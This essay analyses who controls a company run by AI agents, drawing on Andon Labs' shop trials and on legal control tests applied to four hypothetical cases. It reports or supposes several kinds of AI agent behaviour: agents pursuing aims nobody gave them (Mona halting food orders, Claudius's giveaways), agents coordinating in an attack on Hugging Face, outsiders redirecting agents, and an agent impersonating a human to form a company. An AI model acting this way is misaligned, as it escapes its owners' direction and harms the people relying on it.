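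Andon Labs' AI agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for its Stockholm café, which had no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes these details from Andon Labs' report, which adds that the baristas put Mona's odder purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". One barista complained that Mona sent him messages at night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself. His salary was good, and Petersson said in Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* that Andon Labs would have stepped in if it had not been.

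The café drew 50 to 80 customers a day in its first weeks. By November it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days the fees for the AI model matched or exceeded the takings (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*). A decision Mona made in the summer may be part of the reason. According to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), Mona stopped ordering pastries and fresh food altogether after noticing that unsold pastries were going to waste. That left one packaged chocolate ball on the menu, and people who came in for lunch walked out again.

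Andon Labs could have reversed that order but apparently let it stand for months, perhaps deliberately. The founders told Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) that they run the San Francisco shop to find out what agents can and cannot handle, and they have written that they monitor every interaction there. Unlike most owners, a lab that wants to record mistakes has a reason not to correct them.

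Andon Labs replaced the supplier of Mona's model without closing the café, switching from Google's Gemini to a model from OpenAI.

### Factories, driverless taxis and batteries

Many machines have run without people nearby for decades, most of them using ordinary automation. Engineers fix the task in advance, and the software carries it out or looks for the best setting within limits they chose. An AI agent with open-ended discretion also decides which tasks to do. One test is whether the software could take the business into a new line of work without anyone reprogramming it. Luna could do so, for example by selling surfboards, but a program that places bids on behalf of a battery could not.

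The table covers one well-known example of each kind of asset in the invented company.

| Asset | Who holds title | What software decides | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANUC's robot factory in Japan | FANUC | How machines make and assemble parts during unattended periods | What to make, how to program the machines, when to repair them |
| Waymo's driverless taxis in the United States | Waymo | Steering, speed, lanes and stops | Where the service runs, and answers to questions from the cars |
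| The Hornsdale battery in South Australia | A company belonging to Neoen | When to charge and discharge, and at what price to bid | Contracts, limits on trading, how much power to hold in reserve |

FANUC makes industrial robots, and since 2001 it has used robots to build them in a "lights-out" plant, which can run in the dark. Press accounts from the early 2000s reported that the plant made about 50 robots a day and ran unsupervised for up to 30 days at a time. The machines repeat work that FANUC's engineers specified, and people have to write new programs for a new product. An empty factory is therefore poor evidence that people have stopped directing it. An agent would direct a plant like this only if someone also let it write the programs and take customers' orders.

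A Waymo car drives itself, but in confusing situations, such as when traffic cones may or may not close a lane, it can send a question and camera images to a remote worker. Waymo said in 2024 that workers in this "fleet response" system answer the question or suggest a path, while the software keeps control of the car. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

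That ratio works only if few cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many cars stopped at dark traffic lights and sent requests for confirmation that they could go. Waymo said the surge of requests caused a backlog. Cars blocked junctions while they waited, and Waymo suspended the service. The company could still stop the whole fleet, even though its staff could not keep up with individual cars. An owner of 200 autonomous trucks might also be able to stop them all but not keep up with each one, and stopping the whole fleet is an expensive way to correct one truck. Waymo also develops the driving software, so in this case the same company owns the vehicles and sets their purpose.

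Several parties share the direction of the Hornsdale battery. Neoen, a French energy company, owns it through a local subsidiary. Tesla supplied the equipment and Autobidder, the software that trades the battery's power in Australia's main electricity market, where prices change every five minutes. When the battery opened in 2017, a contract reserved 70 of its 100 megawatts for the state government to keep the grid stable, and Neoen could trade with the other 30.

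Hornsdale also shows why a physical trial is better evidence than paperwork. For several months in 2019, the company that owned the battery offered the grid more emergency backup than the battery could provide. The shortfall came to light in October, when a coal-fired unit in Queensland failed and the battery did not respond as it should have. A court later fined the company A$900,000. (Rules on who answers for running such equipment are a separate matter.)

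This kind of bidding software already resembles the battery agent in the invented company. None of the three cases has an agent that chooses customers, buys materials and reschedules the machines accordingly. The invented company's agents would gain most of their influence over its purpose through those decisions.

### Checking more work with the same people

Some evidence on how much people still check AI agents' work comes from software development and AI research, where the work leaves a written record. A July 2026 report covered 802 developers whose output had doubled. If output doubles and the hours available for review stay the same, each piece of work gets half as much review time on average. An organisation has to choose to avoid this, for example by hiring reviewers or checking only the riskiest work.

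In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of who leads its AI research. It classed Claude as leading under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, with humans still supervising. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings, and a model may give too much credit to work by another version of itself, so the exact share is doubtful. The size of the rise is harder to explain by rating error alone, unless the ratings also became much more lenient over those six months. If the trend is even roughly right, a finding about who directs a team could be out of date within half a year.

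METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had coordinated with each other in July's attack on Hugging Face. This shows that a company can own and host agents without directing what they do.

### How close real firms have come

Andon Market and the café are closest to case 2, in which the owner approves decisions without reading them while the agents pursue her stated aim. Andon Labs set the goal, and Luna and Mona make most of the daily decisions. But Andon Labs reads far more than the owner in case 2 does, and its overrides have worked, so the shops also partly resemble case 1.

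Case 3, in which an outsider changes what the agents pursue, has happened briefly and on a small scale. The employee who got Mihir declared chief executive had no formal authority over Claudius, and the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom obtained goods, including a live fish, that no sensible shopkeeper would have bought. In both trials the owners had invited people to try this, and the results were public. An outsider who wanted to keep using a firm's machines would act less conspicuously.

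Claudius's discounts bear on case 4, where the agents pursue an aim that nobody gave them. Anthropic suspects that many of its agents' problems came from their training to be helpful, which led them to make decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Claudius kept giving things away, though nobody had asked it to. Mona's campaign against waste was similar, since Mona pursued one sensible aim at the expense of the profit it was meant to earn. Neither agent resisted correction, and Anthropic reduced Claudius's discounts with better instructions. Both habits also cost money, so they showed up in the accounts.

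The attack on Hugging Face is more worrying, because the agents there acted together against another company, but they were not running a business.

The shops' results may not apply to heavy industry. One person could read all of Luna's daily decisions, but not the invented company's 20,000. Closing Andon Market for a day would cost about $130 in sales, so its owner can use the override on a suspicion, while a factory owner with $3 million at stake would hesitate. People in the shops also unpack every box and serve every customer, so they have many chances to refuse a strange order. The baristas could leave 120 eggs on a shelf, but a milling machine would cut whatever part the agents sent it.

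The shops' losses are also a poor guide to how well agents would run a factory. Luna and Mona had to attract passing customers, guess at local tastes and manage staff who sometimes came late. A plant that makes standard parts for forty regular customers would need less of this work, and its sensors would give the agents better information than a shop's security cameras do. Agents might therefore schedule machine tools competently even if they can't sell enough in a café, and an owner could have good reason to hand over a factory before anyone has shown that an agent can run a café at a profit.

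## Legal tests of who controls a company

If the owner of the invented company handed her whole factory over to AI agents, the law would still treat someone as in control of it. Lawmakers faced a similar problem long before AI, because people who wanted to hide their part in a business often put it in someone else's name. Anti-money-laundering rules, US securities law, UK company law and international accounting standards each contain a test of control, and some of these tests describe de facto direction quite well. But an AI agent can't meet any of them, because each test applies only to a person, which in law means a human or an organisation such as a company.

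### The search for a beneficial owner

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets the anti-money-laundering standards that most countries follow. Its Recommendations, adopted in 2012 and last updated in June 2026, define a company's beneficial owner as the natural person (a human) who ultimately owns or controls it. This includes anyone with ultimate effective control, even if they hold no shares. A company can have several beneficial owners, but all of them must be human.

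Read on its own, this definition could cover whoever directs the firm. A bank that is checking a business customer, however, works through a fixed sequence, which FATF set out in an interpretive note in the 2025 edition:

1. The bank identifies any humans who ultimately have a controlling ownership interest. A country may set a threshold for this, such as 25% of the company.
2. If the bank doubts that those people are the beneficial owners, or if nobody controls the company through ownership, it looks for humans who control the company by other means.
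3. If it still has no name, it identifies the human who holds the position of senior managing official.

These are "cascading measures", so the bank moves to the next step only when the one before has not identified a beneficial owner. The woman in the example owns 100% of the company, so the search ends with her at step 1, as it normally would in all four cases of the firm. The bank does not need to find out whether she reads the agents' reports, who can change the agents' instructions, or whether the trucks would stop if she ordered it.

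The bank would reopen the search at step 2 if it had a doubt, usually that the shareholder is a front for someone else. In case 4, where the agents pursue an aim that nobody gave them, she keeps the profits and nobody has asked her to hold the shares on their behalf, so she is not a front. If the bank searched anyway, it would find no human at step 2, and step 3 would lead back to her because she is the sole director.

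In Case 3, where an outsider changes what the agents pursue, the bank has slightly more to notice. FATF lists, as one example of a reason to doubt earlier information about a customer, a material change in how the account operates that does not fit the customer's business. Payments would show half the steel orders moving to an unknown supplier, but they might not show the factory starting to cut weapon parts for an existing customer at the old price.

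Starting with ownership is practical because a bank can check a shareholding against documents in a few minutes. It could hardly ask every business customer for a demonstration of who can direct the company.

### Three versions of the rule

The UK goes further than FATF's sequence. Since 2016, most UK companies have had to identify their "people with significant control". These include anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, has the right to appoint or remove most of the board, or "has the right to exercise, or actually exercises, significant influence or control" over the company. A further condition covers people behind trusts and partnerships. According to the government's guidance, being able to direct a company's activities is a sign of control, while being able to ensure that the company generally adopts the activities one wants is a sign of significant influence.

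This is close to the definition of de facto direction, and someone can qualify even if another person holds a majority of the shares. The company has to name everyone who qualifies, so the outsider in case 3 could belong on the register alongside the owner. But the guidance normally exempts suppliers, lenders and professional advisers unless their role goes well beyond the usual one, so a model developer would have a good initial argument for staying off the register. A thief with the owner's password would have no such argument, but nobody would report him. Company Record's *Shadow Directors and the People the Register Doesn't Name* makes the same complaint about recent UK reforms, which have tightened the rules on information about people on the register but done almost nothing about the people missing from it.

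From 10 July 2027, European Union Regulation 2024/1624 will apply directly in every member state. A human with an ownership interest of 25% or more will count as a beneficial owner. Companies will no longer be able to stop searching once they find a large shareholder, and will also have to look for anyone who controls them by other means. A company that can find no beneficial owner will have to record that and give details of its senior managers, rather than present a manager as the beneficial owner.

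United States law briefly moved the same way. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, a company had to report its large owners and anyone with "substantial control". The Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, interpreted this to include substantial influence over important decisions, such as which business the company is in. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted domestic companies from reporting but not foreign ones, as Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance* describes. Under that exemption, the invented company would not have to report anyone if its owner had formed it in Ohio.

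### The power to direct

US securities law has the broadest wording. Laster (2026) writes in *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* that after the crash of 1929, Congress wanted to reach people who used others to break the law for them. A 1933 bill defined a "dummy" to include a person who had nominal power but was morally or legally obliged to act as someone else directed. In 1934, a congressman explained that the aim was to catch "the man who stands behind the scenes". Congress left "control" undefined because it did not think it could list all the ways of exercising it.

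The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a uniform definition of control in 1948, which remains almost unchanged in Rule 405. Control means having, directly or indirectly, "the power to direct or cause the direction of the management and policies" of a company or other person. The power can come from voting shares, from a contract "or otherwise". A person can therefore have control without owning shares, and no fixed percentage of shares decides who has it. The definition doesn't require the power to have been used, so the owner in case 2, who approves everything unread, still has control.

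This definition does not limit who can have the power to direct management. In case 4, the agents arguably have it, because they make 20,000 decisions a day and would continue regardless of what the owner wanted. But the 1933 and 1934 securities acts impose liability on "every person who" controls a wrongdoer, and the legal meaning of "person" covers individuals, companies, partnerships, trusts and governments. An AI agent is none of these, so it cannot legally be the controller even if it meets the definition of control.

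The definition works better in case 3. Laster shows that the 1934 Congress meant "control" to cover actual control as well as legally enforceable control. The owner could have enforceable control through her shares while the outsider has actual control, and both would meet the definition.

Proving that an outsider controls the firm could be difficult. *Control Person Liability*, a practitioners' text, describes *Maher v. Durango Metals*, in which a federal appeals court held that a contractual right to acquire control was not enough to make its holder a controller. The text also notes that American courts disagree about what makes someone a control person. Under the reasoning in *Maher*, a hacker who might later get the owner's password does not yet control the firm, while a developer that can already change the agents' goals is in a different position because it does not have to acquire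 that ability.

Lawyers have accepted this uncertainty for decades. Laster quotes one who wrote in 1966 that the answer depends on the company's whole internal situation and some of its history. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclaimer of control* (1947), a company that registers securities may deny that control exists if the question is open to reasonable doubt, but it must then state the material facts. For a manufacturer run by AI agents, those facts might include who can rewrite the agents' instructions. The invented company has a single shareholder and sells no shares to the public, so it would probably never have to file such a statement.

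The wording of a control test matters more for a firm run by AI agents than for most firms. Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, distinguishes two approaches to shareholders with less than half the votes. Under the functional approach, a court asks who actually controls the company's conduct, and it considers contracts, powerful jobs and past behaviour as well as votes. Under the formal approach, it asks who controls the board, mainly through votes. In the invented company, the owner controls the board in all four cases because she is its only member. A court that looked only at control of the board would miss what happens between the board and the AI agents.

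Delaware's legislature moved towards the formal approach in 2025 by defining "controlling stockholder" to exclude anyone with less than a third of the votes. Laster argues that this departs from more than a century of American law, and his survey of statutes supports him. He counts 13 states whose securities laws presume control at some level between 10% and 25%, and none that uses a threshold to rule control out. However, he has a stake in the dispute, which concerns his own court's decisions, and he chose statutes whose purposes resemble those of fiduciary duties (the duties of loyalty and care that controllers owe). He leaves out federal tax law, for example, where two companies generally need an 80% ownership link to file a joint return.

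In one of his examples, the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, the Commission did not have to rely on companies to name their own controllers. It could hold a hearing and declare that a person had a "controlling influence" over a power company, even if that person owned few or no shares. An official with a similar power could examine the software and contracts of an AI-run firm, but would still have to identify a person who controlled it.

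### Directors in all but name

Under section 250 of the UK Companies Act 2006, anyone who fills the role of a director counts as one, whatever their title. Someone who does the job without a valid appointment is a de facto director and has the same duties as a properly appointed one.

According to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2020), a de facto director must do things that only a director could do, and managers below board level do not qualify. Courts judge this objectively, so a sincere belief that one was not acting as a director is no defence. *Dangers of acting as a de facto or shadow director*, from the English accountancy body ICAEW, gives examples such as taking responsibility for a company's finances, being the sole signatory on its bank account, and appointing senior managers. An AI agent could do most of this. Luna already handles a shop's banking and hires its staff, although Andon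 Labs remains the employer. A human who did as much in a larger company, without being appointed a director, might well be a de facto director.

A shadow director instructs a company's board without sitting on it. Section 251 of the Act (*Part 10 A company's directors*) defines one as a person "in accordance with whose directions or instructions" the company's directors "are accustomed to act". A person does not become a shadow director merely by giving professional advice or by giving instructions under a statutory power. Witney concludes that it is quite hard to become one, since it is not enough for the directors to seek an outsider's advice.

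The leading case on the definition of a shadow director is *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell* (Court of Appeal, 2000), which concerned two men who had advised a failed travel company without being its directors. The court said the definition was meant to identify people, other than professional advisers, with real influence over a company's affairs. That influence need not cover everything the company does. A court decides from the evidence whether a communication was a direction, whatever the parties called it, and even advice can count as one. It is not necessary to show that the directors gave up their own judgement or saw themselves as subordinate. But in *Re Unisoft Group Ltd (No 3)* (1994), the judge held that "accustomed to act" refers to regular conduct over a period, so obeying a single instruction does not count.

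The agents in case 2 can't be shadow directors because the section requires a person. Under the UK's general rules for reading statutes, that word covers bodies of people such as companies and clubs, but not software. The owner's conduct does fit "accustomed to act", taken literally, because she routinely approves whatever the agents propose. If she approved a human operations manager's proposals as consistently, a court could ask whether he was a shadow director.

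In case 3 the outsider is a person, but the owner, who is the only director, may never have heard from him. He changes the agents' goals, the agents change their proposals, and she approves them without reading them. Her decisions follow his wishes as closely as if he instructed her directly. A prosecutor could rely on *Deverell* to argue that he has real influence and that her ignorance of it should not protect him. His lawyer would reply that the director has to receive a direction as a direction, and that the advisers in *Deverell* were known to the people they dealt with. The reply seems slightly stronger on the wording of the section, which ties the test to the directors' habits rather than to the machines. Calling him a de facto director might work better if he chose the factory's products or customers, since those are decisions for a board.

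### Control in group accounts

A parent company has to include the businesses it controls in its group accounts. IFRS 10, the international accounting standard on the subject, has applied since 2013 in many countries, though American companies generally follow separate rules. An investor controls a business only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It has power over the business, meaning existing rights that give it the current ability to direct the activities that most affect the business's returns.
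- It has exposure, or rights, to variable returns from its involvement, such as dividends that rise and fall with the business's performance.
- It can use its power to affect the amount of those returns.

Means distinguished an owner's interests in a business from an owner's powers over it, and for control IFRS 10 requires one party to have both. Its last condition is that the party can use its power to affect its own returns. This excludes a manager who runs a business purely on someone else's behalf, because he uses his power for their returns. Decisions that an investor delegates to such a manager count as the investor's own for accounting purposes.

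Suppose the woman owns the invented company through a parent company that prepares accounts under IFRS. In cases 1 and 2, the parent would count as controlling the company because it can direct purchasing, production and sales, it receives the profits, and it keeps its power even if it doesn't use it. If the accountants treat the AI agents like a delegated manager, all 20,000 daily decisions count as the parent's.

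Under IFRS 10, a right gives power only if its holder has the practical ability to use it, a condition the other tests lack or spell out less fully. Possible barriers include financial penalties, lack of the information needed to use the right, and a lack of other managers who could do the work. The owner of the invented company may face all three. Changing agents would cost her $3 million, two hours of reading covers 0.6% of their decisions, and nobody else may know how to run the plant. These barriers give an accountant grounds to question whether the parent has control, but the accountant would probably still find that it does, because its directors could at least vote to close the business.

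The test is less useful against an outsider, because it requires power to come from rights. A thief with a stolen login can redirect every machine in the factory but has no right to do so. A developer may have a contractual right to update its model, but if it charges the same fee however much the factory earns, it has little of the required exposure to the factory's results. It would be closer to having control if it took a share of the profits and could choose the agents' goals.

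### The tests applied to the four cases

The table compares these results with de facto direction. For IFRS 10, "owner" means the parent company through which she holds her shares.

| Test | Case 1: the agents follow the owner's orders | Case 2: she approves unread, and they pursue her aim | Case 3: an outsider changes what they pursue | Case 4: they pursue an aim nobody gave them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
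| De facto direction | Owner | Owner over purpose, agents over operations | Outsider | Agents |
| FATF beneficial owner | Owner | Owner | Owner, and the outsider only if a doubt reopens the search | Owner |
| UK significant control | Owner | Owner | Owner, and the outsider unless an exemption applies | Owner |
| Rule 405 | Owner | Owner | Owner, and the outsider if someone can prove his power | Owner |
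| UK shadow director | Nobody | Nobody | Doubtful, as he directs the agents and not the board | Nobody |
| UK de facto director | Nobody | Nobody | Possibly the outsider, if he makes board-level decisions | Nobody |
| IFRS 10 | Owner | Owner | Usually the owner | Owner, or nobody if she cannot use her rights in practice |

Nobody meets the UK director tests in cases 1 and 2, because the owner is already a properly appointed director and no other person is acting as one.

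In case 3, the law has a reasonable chance of reaching the outsider once someone knows he exists. The words "or otherwise" in Rule 405 and "actually exercises" in the UK's definition are broad enough to cover a person who works through software. The main difficulty is getting evidence, such as who changed which instruction and when, and better records would help.

Better records would not solve case 4. Even if an investigator had every log and contract and could establish that no human chose what the factory was doing, the beneficial ownership tests would still identify the owner. That would be correct, because she owns the shares, but her entry in a register would be the same as in case 1, even though she runs the firm in case 1 and has practically no role in running it in case 4.

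### Knobel's company without a human

In *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?* (May 2025), Andres Knobel, lead researcher on beneficial ownership at the campaign group Tax Justice Network, describes four situations. In two of them, a human keeps control. AI might forge identity papers for that human, like the old trick of using a nominee, or set up companies in bulk, like the trade in ready-made "shelf" companies. In the other two, AI controls a company that either a human or the AI itself registered.

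Knobel compares a company registered by AI to circular ownership, and does not think it would be entirely new. In his example, John sets up Company A, which creates and owns Company B. John then transfers his shares in Company A to Company B. Each company now owns the other, and no human appears in the chain of ownership. But John still manages the bank accounts, signs the contracts and makes the key decisions, so an investigator who looks for who controls the companies will find him.

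The comparison is useful because the invented company in case 4 has the reverse problem. In John's circle, ownership leads nowhere and control leads to a human. In case 4, control leads nowhere and ownership leads to a human. FATF's sequence can produce a name either way, since one kind of evidence makes up for the lack of the other. It would fail if both problems occurred together, as they would if two companies owned each other and AI agents ran them both. The bank would then have to fall back on a senior manager, and there might not be one. (Some legal scholars think that existing law may already permit companies with no human member.)

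Knobel considers control the main challenge. He excludes simple automation, such as a program that buys gold below one price and sells it above another, because the human who wrote the instructions still controls the result. He is concerned with AI that has substantial autonomy and acts in ways its developers cannot always predict, explain or control. In his view, a founder with no technical background who only paid for such a system could not reasonably count as the beneficial owner on the basis of control. The founder might still be registered as the owner as a legal "shortcut".

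Knobel infers a loss of control too readily. A taxi passenger can change the destination without predicting the driver's turns, and the owner in case 2 can change where the truck ends up without predicting which truck will collect the steel. Whether she directs the firm depends on whether the agents would respond if she wanted something else. Knobel's argument is right about case 4 and about an owner whose only instruction is to make money, but it doesn't show that every owner of a firm run by unpredictable software has lost control.

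Knobel's first remedy is to add benefit to the tests of ownership and control. Tax Justice Network's *Glossary Proposals to reform Recommendation 25* (2022) had already suggested that FATF's definition should include a natural person who "obtains or may obtain a benefit" from a company, and Colombia counts the right to dividends. People will probably keep using AI-run companies to enrich themselves, so Knobel's article proposes that registers collect information about assets, bank accounts and payments to identify these people. He would also consider making those who benefit liable for the harm such companies cause.

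Tracing who gains financially would help with some versions of case 3. If a steel supplier had paid to influence the purchasing agent, its extra sales would be a clue. But Knobel would include any human who benefits "in some way", which, read literally, covers employees, lenders and all forty of the factory's customers. Narrowing the test to people who receive profits would identify the shareholder again. An outsider who wanted weapon parts rather than money might receive no payment, and in case 4 the owner would still collect the dividends.

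Knobel proposed a second remedy that August in *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025). He imagines someone asking an AI agent to design the most appealing shoe. The agent decides to test the design by selling shoes, so it impersonates a human, forms a company and opens a bank account. The person who asked for the design might never know. To prevent this, Knobel would require every company to have at least one human, who would prove their identity in person to an official, perhaps at a police station or a bank, when the company is formed and whenever its ownership changes. Countries could also require a local resident or have a licensed professional confirm that the human exists.

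In-person checks would be slower than remote company formation, which can take under two hours in Estonia. Knobel would suspend remote formation for now, but EU law requires member states to offer it for at least some private companies. It is also unclear how common the problem is. Knobel writes that "humanless" companies may already exist unnoticed. *Predictions and facts*, from Open Ownership, an organisation that helps governments build ownership registers, reports no known case in which AI owned and controlled a company without human involvement. Neither statement is strong evidence, because few countries let the public search their beneficial ownership registers.

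### Why the law wants a name

The obvious reply to Knobel is that the law is meant to take this "shortcut", because tax collectors, creditors and injured neighbours need someone they can question, sue or fine. It may not matter to them whether that person chose the truck's route. Open Ownership takes roughly this view. It wants beneficial owners to remain strictly human, and suggests that countries may need to verify that companies' directors and owners are people. Knobel's own rule has much the same purpose. ACAMS Today explains that an AI agent, unlike a human criminal, is not deterred by the threat of jail.

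In FATF's last step, a bank that can find nobody who owns or controls a company names a senior manager instead, so that there is a human to contact.

Making the owner liable could also give her more reason to check her agents. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an owner with very good agents had little reason to check them, because knowing what they knew was worth only about 2% of the best possible profit. If that profit is $1 million, knowing is worth about $20,000. If there is also a 1% chance that the agents are doing something that will cost her $5 million in damages, and she would stop it if she knew, then knowing is worth another $50,000, or about $70,000 in all. With these invented figures, the threat of liability more than triples the value of checking.

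So the reply supports keeping a human name on the register, but gives little reason to think that the person named runs the firm. Liability is an effective incentive only if the owner can find the problem and stop it, and in cases 3 and 4 she may be able to do neither. Limited liability also weakens the incentive, because the company would normally pay the damages and the owner would usually lose no more than her investment, which might be small.

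A rule that every company must have one human might also create a market for figureheads. Someone with few assets could sign up for a hundred companies, prove their identity at the police station each time, and never learn what any of them made. FATF already treats companies with nominee shareholders as potentially higher risk, and Congress worried about "dummies" in 1933. Those figureheads usually had a person behind them whom an investigator might reach, but in case 4 there would be no such person.

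## Rules that bind whoever operates the equipment

A regulator can often identify who is responsible for a factory, truck or power plant without working out who controls the company behind it. Many safety, transport, environmental and energy rules apply to the operator, the party responsible for running a facility or machine, whether or not that party owns it. These rules look promising for a firm run by AI agents because the agents make decisions about the firm's machines rather than its board.

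Each kind of asset has its own rule, and the clearest examples come from different countries. In this example, the invented company therefore has its factory in Michigan, its trucks in Britain and its battery on the North American grid.

### The chemical plant at Muskegon

In 1957 Ott Chemical began making chemicals near Muskegon, Michigan, and its waste badly polluted the soil and groundwater. In 1965 a larger company, CPC International, created a wholly owned subsidiary to buy the business. The subsidiary kept the old managers and went on polluting. A later owner went bankrupt in 1977, and state officials who then examined the site found thousands of leaking and exploding drums.

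The federal government sued CPC and others in 1989 to recover the cost of the cleanup, which would run well into the tens of millions of dollars. It relied on CERCLA, a 1980 law meant to make those responsible for contamination pay for removing it, under which both the owner and the operator of a polluting site can be liable. CPC's subsidiary had owned the plant but no longer existed, so the government needed to show that CPC itself was liable. CPC had changed its name to Bestfoods by the time the case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998).

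CERCLA defines an operator as any person "operating" a facility, which gave the courts little help. The trial court held CPC liable mainly because CPC owned all the subsidiary's shares, chose its board and put CPC officials in senior jobs there. An appeals court disagreed by seven votes to six, holding that a parent operated a plant only if it ran the plant in place of its subsidiary or with its subsidiary in a sort of joint venture.

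The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both views. Justice Souter began the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, with limited liability. A parent company is not normally liable for what its subsidiary does, and nothing in CERCLA changed that. The exception is "piercing the corporate veil", where a court holds the parent liable for the subsidiary's wrongs because someone has misused the separation between the two companies, most notably for fraud.

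A parent company is also liable for its own wrongs, which Souter treated separately from veil-piercing. Anyone who operates a polluting plant is liable, including the plant's owner, the owner's parent or even "a saboteur who sneaks into the facility at night" to release its poisons. A court therefore has to examine what the parent did at the plant. The trial court had mistakenly examined how the parent dealt with the subsidiary instead.

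Souter then defined an operator as someone who "directs the workings of, manages, or conducts the affairs of the facility" (Cannon and Michaels, 2003, *US v. Bestfoods Postscript*). Under CERCLA, those affairs must concern pollution, such as the disposal of hazardous waste or decisions about complying with environmental rules. Souter added that Congress must have meant more than the "mere mechanical activation of pumps and valves".

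Several of the subsidiary's officers also worked for the parent. Courts presume that such a person acts for the subsidiary when doing the subsidiary's business. The presumption weakens if the person does something that helps the parent but is plainly bad for the subsidiary. A parent may also monitor its subsidiary's results, supervise its budgets and set general policies without becoming an operator, because investors ordinarily do these things. It risks becoming one when its own agent's involvement at the plant is more extensive and detailed than normal oversight.

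G.R.D. Williams, CPC's director of governmental and environmental affairs, may have done so. He had no job at the subsidiary, so he could only have been acting for CPC. The trial court had found that he issued directives on how the subsidiary should respond to regulators. The Supreme Court thought this raised the possibility that CPC had operated the plant, and sent the case back for the lower courts to decide.

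So a company that runs a plant's waste ponds is an operator even if it owns no shares in the business, and a parent that appoints every director of a subsidiary is not an operator if it takes no part in handling the waste. This is much closer to a test of de facto direction than one based on who appoints the board, but it covers only direction of operations related to pollution. Alston & Bird's *Environmental & Land Use Briefing* (2020) discusses *PPG Industries v. United States*, in which the government had regulated chromium production and controlled who got the metal during the Second World War. A federal appeals court followed *Bestfoods* and held that the government had not operated the plant in question, because it had not run the plant's waste disposal.

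### Two answerable parties for a driverless truck

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with vehicles that have no driver to hold responsible. To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally under its equipment's control, with nobody watching in order to intervene immediately. The transport secretary may then authorise it for particular places and circumstances. The Act makes two parties responsible for such a vehicle, neither of which has to own it.

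The "authorised self-driving entity", probably the company that makes the vehicle or its driving software, has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. The "no-user-in-charge operator" needs a licence and has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on journeys where nobody on board has to be ready to drive. Both must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. Section 53 of the Act will make it an offence to use a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight.

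The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) suggests that the operator of a fleet would probably handle everything except the driving, including insurance. If a vehicle is privately owned, the owner might still have to insure it and keep it roadworthy, while the operator dealt with breakdowns. One company may be both the self-driving entity and the operator. An operator may also contract out maintenance, data management or even remote operations, but it would keep ultimate legal responsibility.

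Regulations under the Act may also require each of these companies to nominate an individual, with that person's consent, to be responsible for the information it gives the government. If the company then provides false safety information or withholds what it should have provided, the nominated individual also commits the offence, unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

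Most of this is not yet in force. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but nobody can authorise a vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. The government consulted on a draft in the summer of 2026. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the remaining consultation should come around the turn of the year. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation.

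The part of the Act covering permits for passenger services took effect sooner, on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). The national government grants these permits, but for services in London it needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. As of October, the authority had given no date for publishing guidance on how it would decide, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026).

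London's first robotaxis, which run on Uber with technology from the British company Wayve, have ordinary private-hire licences rather than the new permits, so they must carry a human (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). Waymo had no permit for London by November, and Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* puts its likely British debut in 2027. The invented company's trucks carry goods, so the passenger permits would not help them.

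### Aircraft and ships

American aviation rules have separated using an aircraft from owning it for much longer. The federal aviation regulations define operational control, in 14 CFR 1.1, as "the exercise of authority over initiating, conducting or terminating a flight". Under the same section, a person can operate an aircraft "with or without the right of legal control". A charter airline must list in its manual the name and title of everyone it authorises to exercise operational control, so an investigator has a list of humans who are supposed to be able to stop a flight.

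For ships, the International Safety Management Code puts the duties on "the Company". This is the shipowner, unless another party has taken over responsibility for operating the ship and agreed to take on the Code's duties, such as a professional ship manager or a charterer who leases the ship without a crew. The owner must then identify that party to the country where the ship is registered. The Company must appoint someone ashore with direct access to its top management, and make clear that the ship's master has overriding authority on safety and pollution.

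A ship manager takes on these duties by agreement, but a company can become an operator under CERCLA through its conduct alone. The British truck licence is more like the shipping rule, because a company has to apply for it.

### Who answers for a battery

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces standards meant to prevent blackouts on the high-voltage grid, registers owners and operators of generating equipment separately. A Generator Owner owns and maintains the equipment, while a Generator Operator runs it and supplies its energy and related services. A company that does both registers in both categories.

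The owner's duties mostly concern equipment, such as maintaining the devices that disconnect a generator during a fault, while the operator's mostly concern hour-by-hour operation. If the company in charge of the local transmission lines tells the battery's Generator Operator to change its output, the operator must comply unless that would be physically impossible, unsafe or illegal.

Large batteries count as generators for this purpose. Under criteria that NERC has been phasing in, the rules can cover a battery of about 20 megawatts or more if it connects to the grid at 60 kilovolts or more. A 100-megawatt battery, the size of the original one at Hornsdale, would easily qualify. A smaller one behind the factory might not be on either list.

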